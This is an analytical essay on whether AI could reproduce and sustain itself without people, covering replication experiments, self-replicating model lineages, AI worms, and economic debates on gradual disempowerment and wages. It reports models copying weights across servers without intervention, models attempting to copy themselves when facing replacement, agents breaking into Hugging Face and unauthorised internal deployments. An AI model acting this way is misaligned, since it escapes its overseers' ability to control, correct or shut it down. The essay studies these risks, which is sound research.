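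*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. However, a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts would pass about half the time. Failures also add up across stages. A model that completes each of four stages 80 percent of the time will complete all four only 41 percent of the time. The AI Security Institute therefore claimed that a model which can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but did not claim that a model which can do them will succeed.

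In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into a vulnerable server on a test network and set up a working AI model there. The percentages exclude trials in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in more than half of its trials.

| Model | Weights it copied | Trials that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% |
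| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT scores therefore measure how well those models could help another model reproduce. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

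Whether a lineage would grow depends on how many chances each copy gets to spread, as well as on these success rates. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of trials against the first server, but its copies succeeded in only 9 percent against the next and 6 percent against the one after that. At 6 percent, a copy that gets ten chances to spread makes 0.6 new copies on average, and the lineage dies out. With 30 chances it makes 1.8, and the lineage grows unless people remove copies fast enough.

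The targets were also easy, since each had one known kind of weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. O'Reilly is right about the targets, but Claude's score rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and developers have released stronger models since. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

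An Anthropic study from October 2026 looked at much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that small models may be able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes within months. Nolan (2026) describes the main tests in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. In a separate test, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model, slowly, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Neither test showed a model spreading from one set of real boxes to another.

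Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect the number of copies to double every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a million in two months if nobody removed any.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a demonstration of a working AI worm, but weaker reasons to dismiss the forecast, because some household devices are also badly protected.

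All of these tests measured whether models can copy themselves when someone tells them to. Air and colleagues cite two experiments on whether models would try unprompted. In one, more than half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they faced replacement. But one instruction from one person may be enough to start a chain of copies. In the run across four countries, each copy passed the original instruction to the next along with the weights, so later copies had the same goal.

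### Heredity and selection

Selection cannot act on a lineage that reproduces only by copying its weight file, because the copies are identical. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze therefore looked for ways language models could reproduce with variation.

In the main design, each model has a genome, a short program that it outputs as text when prompted. A sealed environment called the box runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to output the same text. The box then prompts the new model, and its output becomes the genome of the next generation. A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the output sometimes contains errors, which act as mutations.

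The first ancestor had about 1.2 million parameters and reproduced for three generations. Between 14 and 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation in the others was fatal because it broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which don't affect how the program runs. An error changed "ever" to "evs." in one comment, and the mutant's children and grandchildren inherited the change.

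Hintze tested selection by starting a population of 100 models from a deliberately poor copier. Every model had the same computing budget, so those that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent because two mutations spread through the whole population. The models therefore met all three of Lewontin's conditions. In an earlier experiment, Hintze selected only for fast replication. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took over, and the population died out one generation later.

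A lineage could also evolve a skill. One carried instructions for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Selecting for higher scores produced a perfect player in 107 steps, which took just over an hour on one graphics processor. Anything not selected for tended to decay. Another lineage began with 100 facts and after 300 steps could answer only 84 of the questions about them.

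Retraining every generation from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also let models copy their weights directly, with small random changes. Across 400 populations, their skill at the same game rose only slightly and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve others survived because a mutation disabled the part of the program that made mutations. From then on they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Selection usually favours accurate copying, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. Hintze therefore thinks evolution in self-copying models may limit itself.

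These models are extremely small. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, about four million times as many as Hintze's first ancestor. Hintze also tried an ordinary language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and had to learn a genome written by another AI. Its offspring learned to recite the genome almost perfectly, but after about two days on a high-end processor, the offspring had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on general tests. Training 100 offspring more thoroughly would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

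The smallest model that could write a working genome had 27 billion parameters, so reproducing it by this kind of teaching would be far too expensive. Hintze thinks Butler's prospect is still far off in the form of lineages of large models competing for energy and computing power. The experiments are good evidence that language models can be a Darwinian population without anyone choosing among them. But the box supplied everything the models needed, and companies do not make new versions of commercial models this way.

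Models may be able to pass on what they learn more easily through notes than through new weights. In the Anthropic tests, according to Nolan, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The later copies had the same weights but inherited what earlier ones had learned. This is heredity, but it would become evolution by natural selection only if copies with different notes spread at different rates. Hintze suggests, but did not test, a related method in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy on an inherited collection of texts.

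### Designing successors

A lineage that only copies itself will soon fall behind the models that laboratories are developing. AI already does much of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. At Google, AI generates 75 percent of new code and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In January, Nolan's (2026) *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* reported that some engineers had stopped writing code altogether.

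The share of code written by AI exaggerates its contribution. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, and guesses that even a 90 percent share would less than double engineers' productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

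AI is also taking over experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

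People still have an advantage in deciding what to try. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest a next step. A second model, acting as judge with access to how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases. Selecting for human mistakes favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

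Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks there is a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If that happens, AI would have taken over the design work, but managers might still decide which large models to train and release, as they do now at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A successor that Claude designed by itself would still depend on people for computing power, as in Harris's model. An AI system that trained and released a successor its developer had not approved would be taking a greater step towards independence, even if that successor were only slightly better.

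### Money and computing power

To grow without its developer's support, a lineage has to pay for computers or take them. Hintze puts the cost of renting an Nvidia H200, a high-end processor, at $100 to $200 for two days. An agent running on one H200 would have to earn about $18,000 to $37,000 a year to keep itself going, and more to pay for copies. Many people earn that much working on a computer, so the sum itself is not an obvious barrier.

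In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* reports that the model came close to success but failed in some curious ways. Today's models are much more capable, so those failures are weak evidence about what an agent could earn now. The arrangement is more informative. Claude's instructions described it as the owner, but Anthropic provided the premises, people did the physical work, and the company could have closed the shop at any time.

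AI systems are not legal persons, so even if an agent can spend money, the bank account or cloud contract it uses normally belongs to a person or company that can cancel it. An agent could partly get around this by using a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the key can spend from, or by having a willing human sign contracts on its behalf. Its independence would then depend on whether it could keep paying its bills after its operator tried to stop it, which is harder than making a profit.

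An AI system could also use computers without paying for them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites the incident as evidence that agents do not always behave as their developers intend. The break-in shows that agents can get into other people's computers when nobody wants them to, which is one step towards copying themselves independently. It does not show that they can do so, because these agents relied on OpenAI's computers to run and were looking for information about their grades, not for somewhere else to run.

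An AI system might be able to reproduce without leaving its developer. Robert Wiblin reports that METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in May that models could already run small unauthorised deployments inside an AI company. Those deployments would use the company's machines and electricity, so the company could switch them off if it found them.

### Computer worms

Computer worms have long spread without anyone's permission. Zhou and Freeman define a worm as a program that copies itself to other computers without human help. Ordinary worms can follow only the methods their programmers gave them. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype worm from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses the models to work out how to infect more. Such a worm needs no rented computers and has no central off switch, so people would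 have to find and clean every infected machine to stop it.

The worm would still depend on other people to buy computers, pay for electricity and replace broken machines. If people stopped making computers, it would disappear with the last working one. The contagious cancer of dogs depends on its hosts in a similar way. An AI worm that also varied and passed on its variations would be feral in Boudry's sense, but still dependent on people.

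Worms also show that people don't always control the software that depends on them. A family that keeps an infected TV box plugged in also keeps the worm running. To stop it, they have to detect and remove the worm or give up the box. The coexistence model requires people to target their help, which they can't do if they don't know which systems they are helping.

### Chips, power stations and repair

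AI depends on people most in the physical world. Chip factories need purified materials, very precise machines, and specialists who can keep those machines working. Power stations need fuel or regular maintenance, and data centres need technicians to replace failed parts. The total number of people required is hard to estimate because the supply chain has no clear boundary. It includes the miners who dig up the copper and the mechanics who service their trucks. Anthropic thinks a halt in AI progress is unlikely, but acknowledges that the pace of chip production or power grid expansion could turn out to be the main limit.

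Copying software does not replace hardware. Suppose people abandoned a data centre, the power somehow stayed on, and 10 percent of the remaining processors failed each year. Half would have failed after about six and a half years. The models could copy their weights a million times in that period, but the number of copies that could run at once would fall. A real data centre would probably fail much sooner, because losing its cooling or power would stop all the processors together.

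AI's ability to restore itself is difficult to capture in a single score because it depends on what has failed. An agent with the right access might restart a whole system without help after a software fault, but it could do very little by itself after a fire at a substation. AI could therefore be close to the autonomy threshold in Lo and Zhao's model for some kinds of failure and far from it for others.

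Robots would have to take over the physical work before AI could do without people. Factories already use many robots, but people install, program and repair them. Anthropic has tested how well Claude can operate a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In June 2026 it reported that its latest models still struggled to move the ball precisely, and that the experiments had not included the harder, low-level parts of controlling a robot. The company also sees signs of a pattern it has already observed in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally the models do most of the work themselves. If that happens in robotics, AI's physical dependence on people could shrink faster than we would expect from these results. But general-purpose robots need motors, batteries and chips, so robots would have to make and repair other robots as well as computers.

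An AI system with money could hire people to do this work instead. It would then depend less on its developer but would still need humans, though only those who worked for it. Everyone else might have no way to influence it, even while AI as a whole still depended on human labour.

The table lists who performs each part of AI's reproduction today and what change would be good evidence that AI no longer needs people for it.

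| Link | Who performs it now | Change that would show independence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Developers, cloud companies and users make nearly all copies; models can copy open weights in tests with easy targets | Copies keep spreading across well-defended computers while people try to remove them |
| Heredity and selection | Developers and users choose which weights, data and methods to pass on; tiny models evolve without such choices in Hintze's experiments | Capable models pass on differences that affect how widely they spread, and no person chooses among them |
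| Designing successors | AI writes most of the code at some laboratories and runs many experiments; people set the direction and decide what to train and release | An AI system trains and releases a better successor without its developer's approval |
| Money and computing power | People and companies own the accounts and computers that agents use | An agent keeps paying for its computers, and for new copies, after its operator tries to stop it |
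| Chips, power and repair | Human workers, with the help of specialised machines | Robots build, power and repair computers and other robots without human workers |

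## What each model predicts about human displacement

The standard competition equations leave out AI's dependence on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Whether AI could displace humans therefore depends partly on which model of AI is right. A few small examples show how much the choice of model matters. Their units are arbitrary, and their values are illustrative, not estimates.

### If AI grows by itself

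AI made the human population smaller in both cases of the earlier rival-population example, which had room for 100 humans or 150 AI systems. No humans remained when each AI system took up 0.9 of a human place, and about 42 remained when each took up 0.5.

But AI can also support people, for example by raising crop yields. Suppose each AI system uses up 0.5 of a human place while its services create 0.7 of one. The competition coefficient a12 is then 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. If everything else stays the same, including a21 = 0.8, the two populations settle at

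N1 = (100 + 0.2 × 150) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 112

N2 = (150 − 0.8 × 100) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 60

In this version of the model, there are 12 percent more people than there would be without AI. AI still has its own growth term and still uses resources that people need, but its overall effect on the human population is now positive, so it no longer excludes people. To predict displacement, we therefore need to know what people get from AI as well as how much land and electricity data centres use.

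But if AI systems stopped helping people and served only one another, a12 would return to 0.5. The human population would then fall from 112 to 42, even though no AI system used more land or electricity than before. People could not prevent this by refusing to maintain AI, because in this model AI does not need them.

### If people build AI

In the extension model, AI has no growth of its own. Let H be the number of humans and A the amount of AI. Each person builds s units of AI a year, and a fraction d of all AI wears out:

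dA/dt = sH − dA

The environment has room for 100 + bA people, where b is the number of human places that each unit of AI adds. If AI does more harm than good, b is negative. The amount of AI stops changing when people build as much as wears out, which happens at A = (s/d)H. If s/d is 0.5, there is one unit of AI for every two people, and the human population settles at

H = 100 / (1 − 0.5b)

This gives 125 humans when b = 0.4 and about 83 when b = −0.4. Harmful AI makes the human population smaller but cannot eliminate it, because AI shrinks along with the people who build it. Even at b = −0.9, which matches the harm that left no humans in the rival-population model, 69 humans remain. These figures describe only where the population settles. If machines lasted for decades, the human population could first fall much lower while the machines wore out, and very small populations can die out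 by chance.

The protection weakens as AI takes over its own upkeep. If AI systems replace 90 percent of worn-out units without human help, and b stays at −0.4, people have to replace only the other tenth, so each person supports ten times as much AI as before.

| Share of worn-out AI that AI replaces by itself | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 | 42 |
| 50% | 71 | 71 |
| 90% | 33 | 167 |
| 99% | 5 | 238 |
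| 100% | 0 | 250 or more |

In this example, humans cannot go extinct until AI can replace every unit, but most of their decline happens before then. Above 100 percent, AI has its own growth term, and the rival-population model applies. Humans might still survive if something else limited AI. For example, if an electricity shortage held AI at 150 units, those units would use up 60 human places at b = −0.4, leaving 40.

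The domesticated-population model makes the same prediction as the extension model as long as people control the number of AI systems, except that b can evolve. If the systems that spread best are those that please their owners at other people's expense, and b gradually falls from 0.4 to −0.4, the human population falls from 125 to 83, even though a person chose to make every copy. In the coupled-system model, how much AI helps people also depends on how much people help AI, and Lo and Zhao found that AI's incentive to help can disappear well before AI is independent.

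### The decline of working horses

The extension model predicts that humans will be protected from displacement because the people who lose places to AI also build it. Horses had no such protection because they didn't build the tractors and cars that replaced them. Those machines never reproduced, yet working horses almost disappeared from American farms.

Horses did well for much of the industrial revolution. In Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht notes that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Railways and steam engines spread throughout that period. A long period of people prospering alongside AI would therefore be weak evidence that they will continue to prosper.

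American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, puts the number of horses and mules on farms at almost 26 million in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940, 7.8 million in 1950 and 3.3 million in 1958. The decline sped up, from 44 percent in the first twenty years to 57 percent in the last eight. Horses lasted longest on small southern farms, where labour was cheap and there was too little work for a tractor.

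Farmers replaced horses and mules with tractors because of cost. Csorba cites a 1943 study in which tractors cut the cost of some operations by up to half compared with mules. The economist Brad DeLong (2015) writes that "at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care". Farmers could reduce their herds without waging war on horses, by selling animals or letting old ones die without replacing them. From 1948 to 1958, about 40 percent of the horses and mules that left farms were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

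Tractors displaced horses without competing with them for oats. In 1915 about 93 million acres of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and by 1960 only about 5 million did. Farmers could use the freed land for something else, and *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that in 1944 they spent roughly 1.1 billion fewer hours growing feed than they had around 1920. So humans get little protection from the fact that machines need neither food nor oxygen, because displacement requires only that whoever controls the resources stops using them to support those who are displaced.

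The country was far richer in 1958 than in 1920, so a lack of money does not explain the decline in horses either. People kept few horses for pleasure. In 1956 about 15 percent of the horses and mules on farms, roughly 600,000 animals, did no work or were only for riding. They equaled about 2 percent of the number on farms in 1920.

The model of human-built AI can represent this kind of displacement with a small change. Suppose 10 of the 100 people build and own all the AI, and each unit takes 0.4 of a place, always from the other 90 people. If each owner has 5 units, AI takes 20 places and 70 of the 90 remain. If each owner has 20 units, only 10 remain, and at 22.5 units none do. The amount of AI doesn't fall as the 90 decline, because the people who build it are doing well.

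### Competition between groups that use AI

The owners in this example might not want to harm anyone, but they may have to compete with one another. In an earlier example, AI did all the useful work in two countries, and the one that spent less on its citizens became stronger.

Suppose a generous country and a frugal one each start by producing 100 units a year. The generous country always spends 70 percent of its output on its citizens and invests 30 percent. The frugal one spends 20 percent and invests 80 percent. If every 10 units of investment add 1 unit to the next year's output, the generous country grows by 3 percent a year and the frugal one by 8 percent. After 50 years, the frugal country produces almost 11 times as much as the generous one and could probably take its territory.

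The less generous country's citizens are not necessarily worse off. They receive less for the first 26 years, but after 50 years they receive about 940 units a year, compared with about 310 in the generous country. Competition for growth can therefore make people richer, provided they keep a fixed share of output. The danger is that nothing in this contest sets a minimum share. Once AI does the work, a country that spends output on its citizens gives up investment that a rival could make.

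Secure borders would also change the outcome, as secure land did in Chu's model of Neanderthals and modern humans. The generous country could remain small and comfortable if the stronger one left it alone. Similarly, a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may survive if it owns something its competitors cannot take, such as a patent, but otherwise its customers can leave.

All of this could happen even if AI were purely an extension of human society, as in Butler's second position. The people who lost out would be those neither group still needed.

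### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They think institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that this need for people's work is most of the reason civilisation serves human interests. If AI can do the work, institutions could stop serving people, even if every AI system does its assigned task and none seeks power.

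In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People therefore do most of the work and determine most of what gets made. If AI replaced their work, most of them would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies would also face the pressure to drop human oversight that Hendrycks described. People might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to keep humans in those jobs.

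Culture has depended on people to pass on its ideas. An idea can spread even if it harms its followers, but a sect that forbids its members to have children dies out if it attracts no converts. AI systems could remove this limit by repeating and refining an idea after it had ruined the people who believed it. They could also test many more variations than people can, so harmful ideas might become persuasive faster than societies learned to resist them.

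Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about mass education and wider voting rights, because states wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing would need much less cooperation from its citizens.

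States that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, are the closest existing comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public services and many government jobs, although citizens have little say in how they are governed. These two countries are better evidence that people can lose political influence than that they will become poor.

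These changes could reinforce one another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, that would solve the immediate problem of lost wages. But citizens would then depend on the government for their income, which it could use to put pressure on them. They would also lose their main way to influence the government, because it would no longer depend on them for revenue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay prosperous but make a shrinking share of decisions. In the absolute kind, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Only the absolute kind resembles competitive exclusion, and even then the bidders may be companies using AI rather than AI systems acting for themselves.

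In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Depending on AI, or letting it do a task that people used to do, does not by itself lead to that. For example, a city that lets software run its traffic lights still controls them if it can change the software or go back to the old system.

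### Property, votes and ownership of the machines

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), point out that horses could not own farms or vote on agricultural policy. People can remain economically important by owning capital even if nobody wants their labour, and they can vote for policies that protect them. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok adds that humans own the AI systems and will spend some of the gains on things that other humans provide. Albrecht thinks horses were also unusually easy to replace because they basically had one job. Human labour would become as unnecessary as theirs only if no purchase in the economy involved human work at any stage.

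People also decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas farmers decided how many foals to breed. A horse that became useless to its owner lost its food and its chance to reproduce at the same time. People who lose their jobs can still have families if they have another source of food and housing. Usefulness therefore affects the size of the human population less directly, mainly through income.

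The debate about gradual disempowerment has concentrated on one of these differences, ownership. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may no longer earn wages, but points out that the income from AI would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Unless AI systems have the wrong goals, he expects power to become concentrated in a few people rather than pass from humans altogether. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

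Kulveit replied that property rights exist only while a state enforces them, so living on capital would make people more dependent on the state's goodwill. Davidson answered that people already depend on that goodwill completely. Another reply pointed out that a worker who loses all her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, so the same weakness in property rights would do much more damage in a society where nobody could fall back on a job.

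Owners would also have to keep their share of a rapidly changing economy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that humanity would, by default, be able to live as a class of investors in a competitive AI economy. Kulveit similarly argues that ordinary investors may find it hard to buy a representative share of the economy while new technology is transforming it. Davidson replies that people could have AI systems invest for them. In the exchange that followed, one participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, with or without an AI adviser. Davidson observed that this restriction would favour the people who could invest, not AI systems.

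So Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it doesn't show that most of them would keep it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge that capital ownership is highly uneven. In the example with 10 owners and 90 others, Davidson explains how the 10 might stay in charge, but what happens to the 90 would depend on what the owners and their governments chose to do.

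Supporting everyone might be cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold, people could keep their present standard of living on 1 percent of its output. Davidson thinks that even keeping all living humans alive indefinitely would cost relatively little, as long as they limited how many children they had. A respondent agreed that the rich could easily afford it but feared that they would rather spend the money on something else, such as simulations of humanity's finest moments. The history of horses supports this worry, since Americans could have afforded to feed 26 million horses in 1958 but did not keep that many. But most people feel more obligation to other people than farmers felt to horses, and people, unlike horses, can demand support.

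### Whether people in power would notice and resist

Davidson also asks why the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They would be few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a century and then let their AI do as it pleased. Once some leaders took such bargains, others might have to follow to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so.

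Kulveit doubts that formal authority guarantees control. In the thirteenth century, English kings had great influence over customs duties and could spend the revenue. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no influence over it. Similarly, officials might keep signing decisions that AI systems had made in the institution's interests.

A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a conflict with Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. On this view, the comparison better supports a violent AI takeover followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere. The objection weakens the example as evidence for a gradual process that nobody resists, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's narrower point that an office can keep its title and ceremonies after losing its power.

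Davidson's most practical objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) develops this idea from sociology and history. Jedlička argues that Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that worsens disempowerment and leave out the opposition it would provoke. Workers, voters and religious groups could organise against AI, some countries could adopt it much more slowly than others, and a trend could stop or reverse. But Jedlička does not expect this opposition to be peaceful, and he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI exists.

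*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to think people might never resist. Culture shapes what people value, so if AI gradually changed the culture, people might come to prefer the result and feel no loss. That could be true of some changes, such as relying on AI for friendship. It is less convincing for income and political rights, because people usually notice when they cannot pay the rent or when the government ignores their votes. The paper also treats economic and political disempowerment as easier to recognise.

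*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for people to correct them. Where they don't, AI would take less influence away from people, but people would also have fewer ways to resist.

The timing of resistance matters as much as its strength. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and tax revolts work because governments need the money. Both become weaker as AI replaces people's work, while votes and property rights last only as long as those in power respect them. *Position* therefore calls for a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to pass one. Horses could never bargain, even in 1920, when American farms depended on almost 26 million horses and mules. People can bargain now because AI cannot yet be built, powered or repaired without them.

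## What each model predicts about trade and wages

Most adults support themselves by selling their work, so their future depends on whether anyone will still want to buy it. The theory of comparative advantage is a reason to think someone will, since even a partner who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. But the theory describes trade between parties, and the four models of AI differ on who the parties are.

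In the earlier example, a human exchanged 1.5 repairs for 1.5 of an AI system's reports. If AI is a rival population, the AI system trades for itself, so it keeps the repairs and may use them to run more copies. If AI is an extension of human society, it is capital, meaning equipment that earns an income for its owner. The owner gets the repairs, so the trade is between two people, one of whom owns a very productive machine.

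Domesticated AI is also property, so its owners sell what it produces, as farmers sell their cows' milk. The model's only further prediction is that owners will breed whichever systems earn them the most. In the coupled-system model, people can charge AI systems or their owners for anything AI needs to grow, such as repairs to power stations. Their wages could be high, but only until machines can do the same work.

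### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known case that people will keep well-paid work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task. He still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have good jobs, many of them similar to those of 2024. His reason is that AI needs computing power, or compute, which is always finite, and human work doesn't. Compute used for one task can't be used for another, and economists call the value of its best alternative use the opportunity cost.

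The full essay, which Smith reposted with clarifications in 2026, gives the example of a medical appointment. In an hour, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value and a human doctor produces $200. But the compute that runs the AI doctor could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A patient who wanted the AI doctor would have to outbid the engineering firms, paying $2,000 for something worth $1,000. The human doctor therefore sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value.

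The result depends on what else the compute could do. Suppose companies build so many computers that the compute's best alternative use is worth only $300 an hour. The AI doctor then costs $300, and the patient comes out $700 ahead. The human doctor can't match that even by working for free, because the patient would gain only $200 from the appointment.

Smith argues that this won't happen, however much compute there is. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI keeps rising without limit. This prediction about demand doesn't follow from the theory of comparative advantage. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo finds instead that when compute is what limits automation, the value of an extra unit falls as compute accumulates, then settles at a constant level above zero.

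Smith does not say that good jobs are guaranteed, because his argument needs a limit on AI that does not also limit humans. Compute is such a limit, but energy isn't, because people need it too. If the owners of AI could turn energy into compute cheaply, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this. He also doubts that energy will become the only limit on AI, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a trend known as Rock's law. In 2026 he said readers could take the essay as a case for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

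### Newman's objections

The blogger Steve Newman answered Smith the same month in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He argued that people's work will often be worse than an AI's, as well as slower, and that few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Most jobs also use up something valuable, such as materials or time in a delivery van, and employers will give these to whoever gets more out of them. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and people may not be able to retrain as fast as the available jobs change.

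The objection about quality is serious only in jobs where extra workers can't make up for lower quality. If an AI system lays bricks five times as fast as a person and costs $300 an hour, a builder can pay a person up to $60 an hour for the same kind of wall. But five mediocre surgeons can't replace one excellent surgeon. One of Newman's readers replied that the AI surgeon would be too expensive, because its owner could earn far more by using it for research. This repeats Smith's argument, which holds only if compute stays scarce.

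The cost of dealing with people could matter even for bricklaying. Suppose an hour of someone's work saves $8 of compute, but an AI manager uses $10 of compute to find the worker, explain the task and check the result. Then nobody would hire that person at any wage. The textbook examples leave out such costs, which is reasonable when both sides work at roughly the same speed.

In the emails that followed, published in *Conversation with Noah Smith* (Newman 2024), Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth would feed and house people when the same land, materials and electricity could go into building chip factories. Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. Economists call even that outcome efficient, because nobody else can gain unless the owner loses something.

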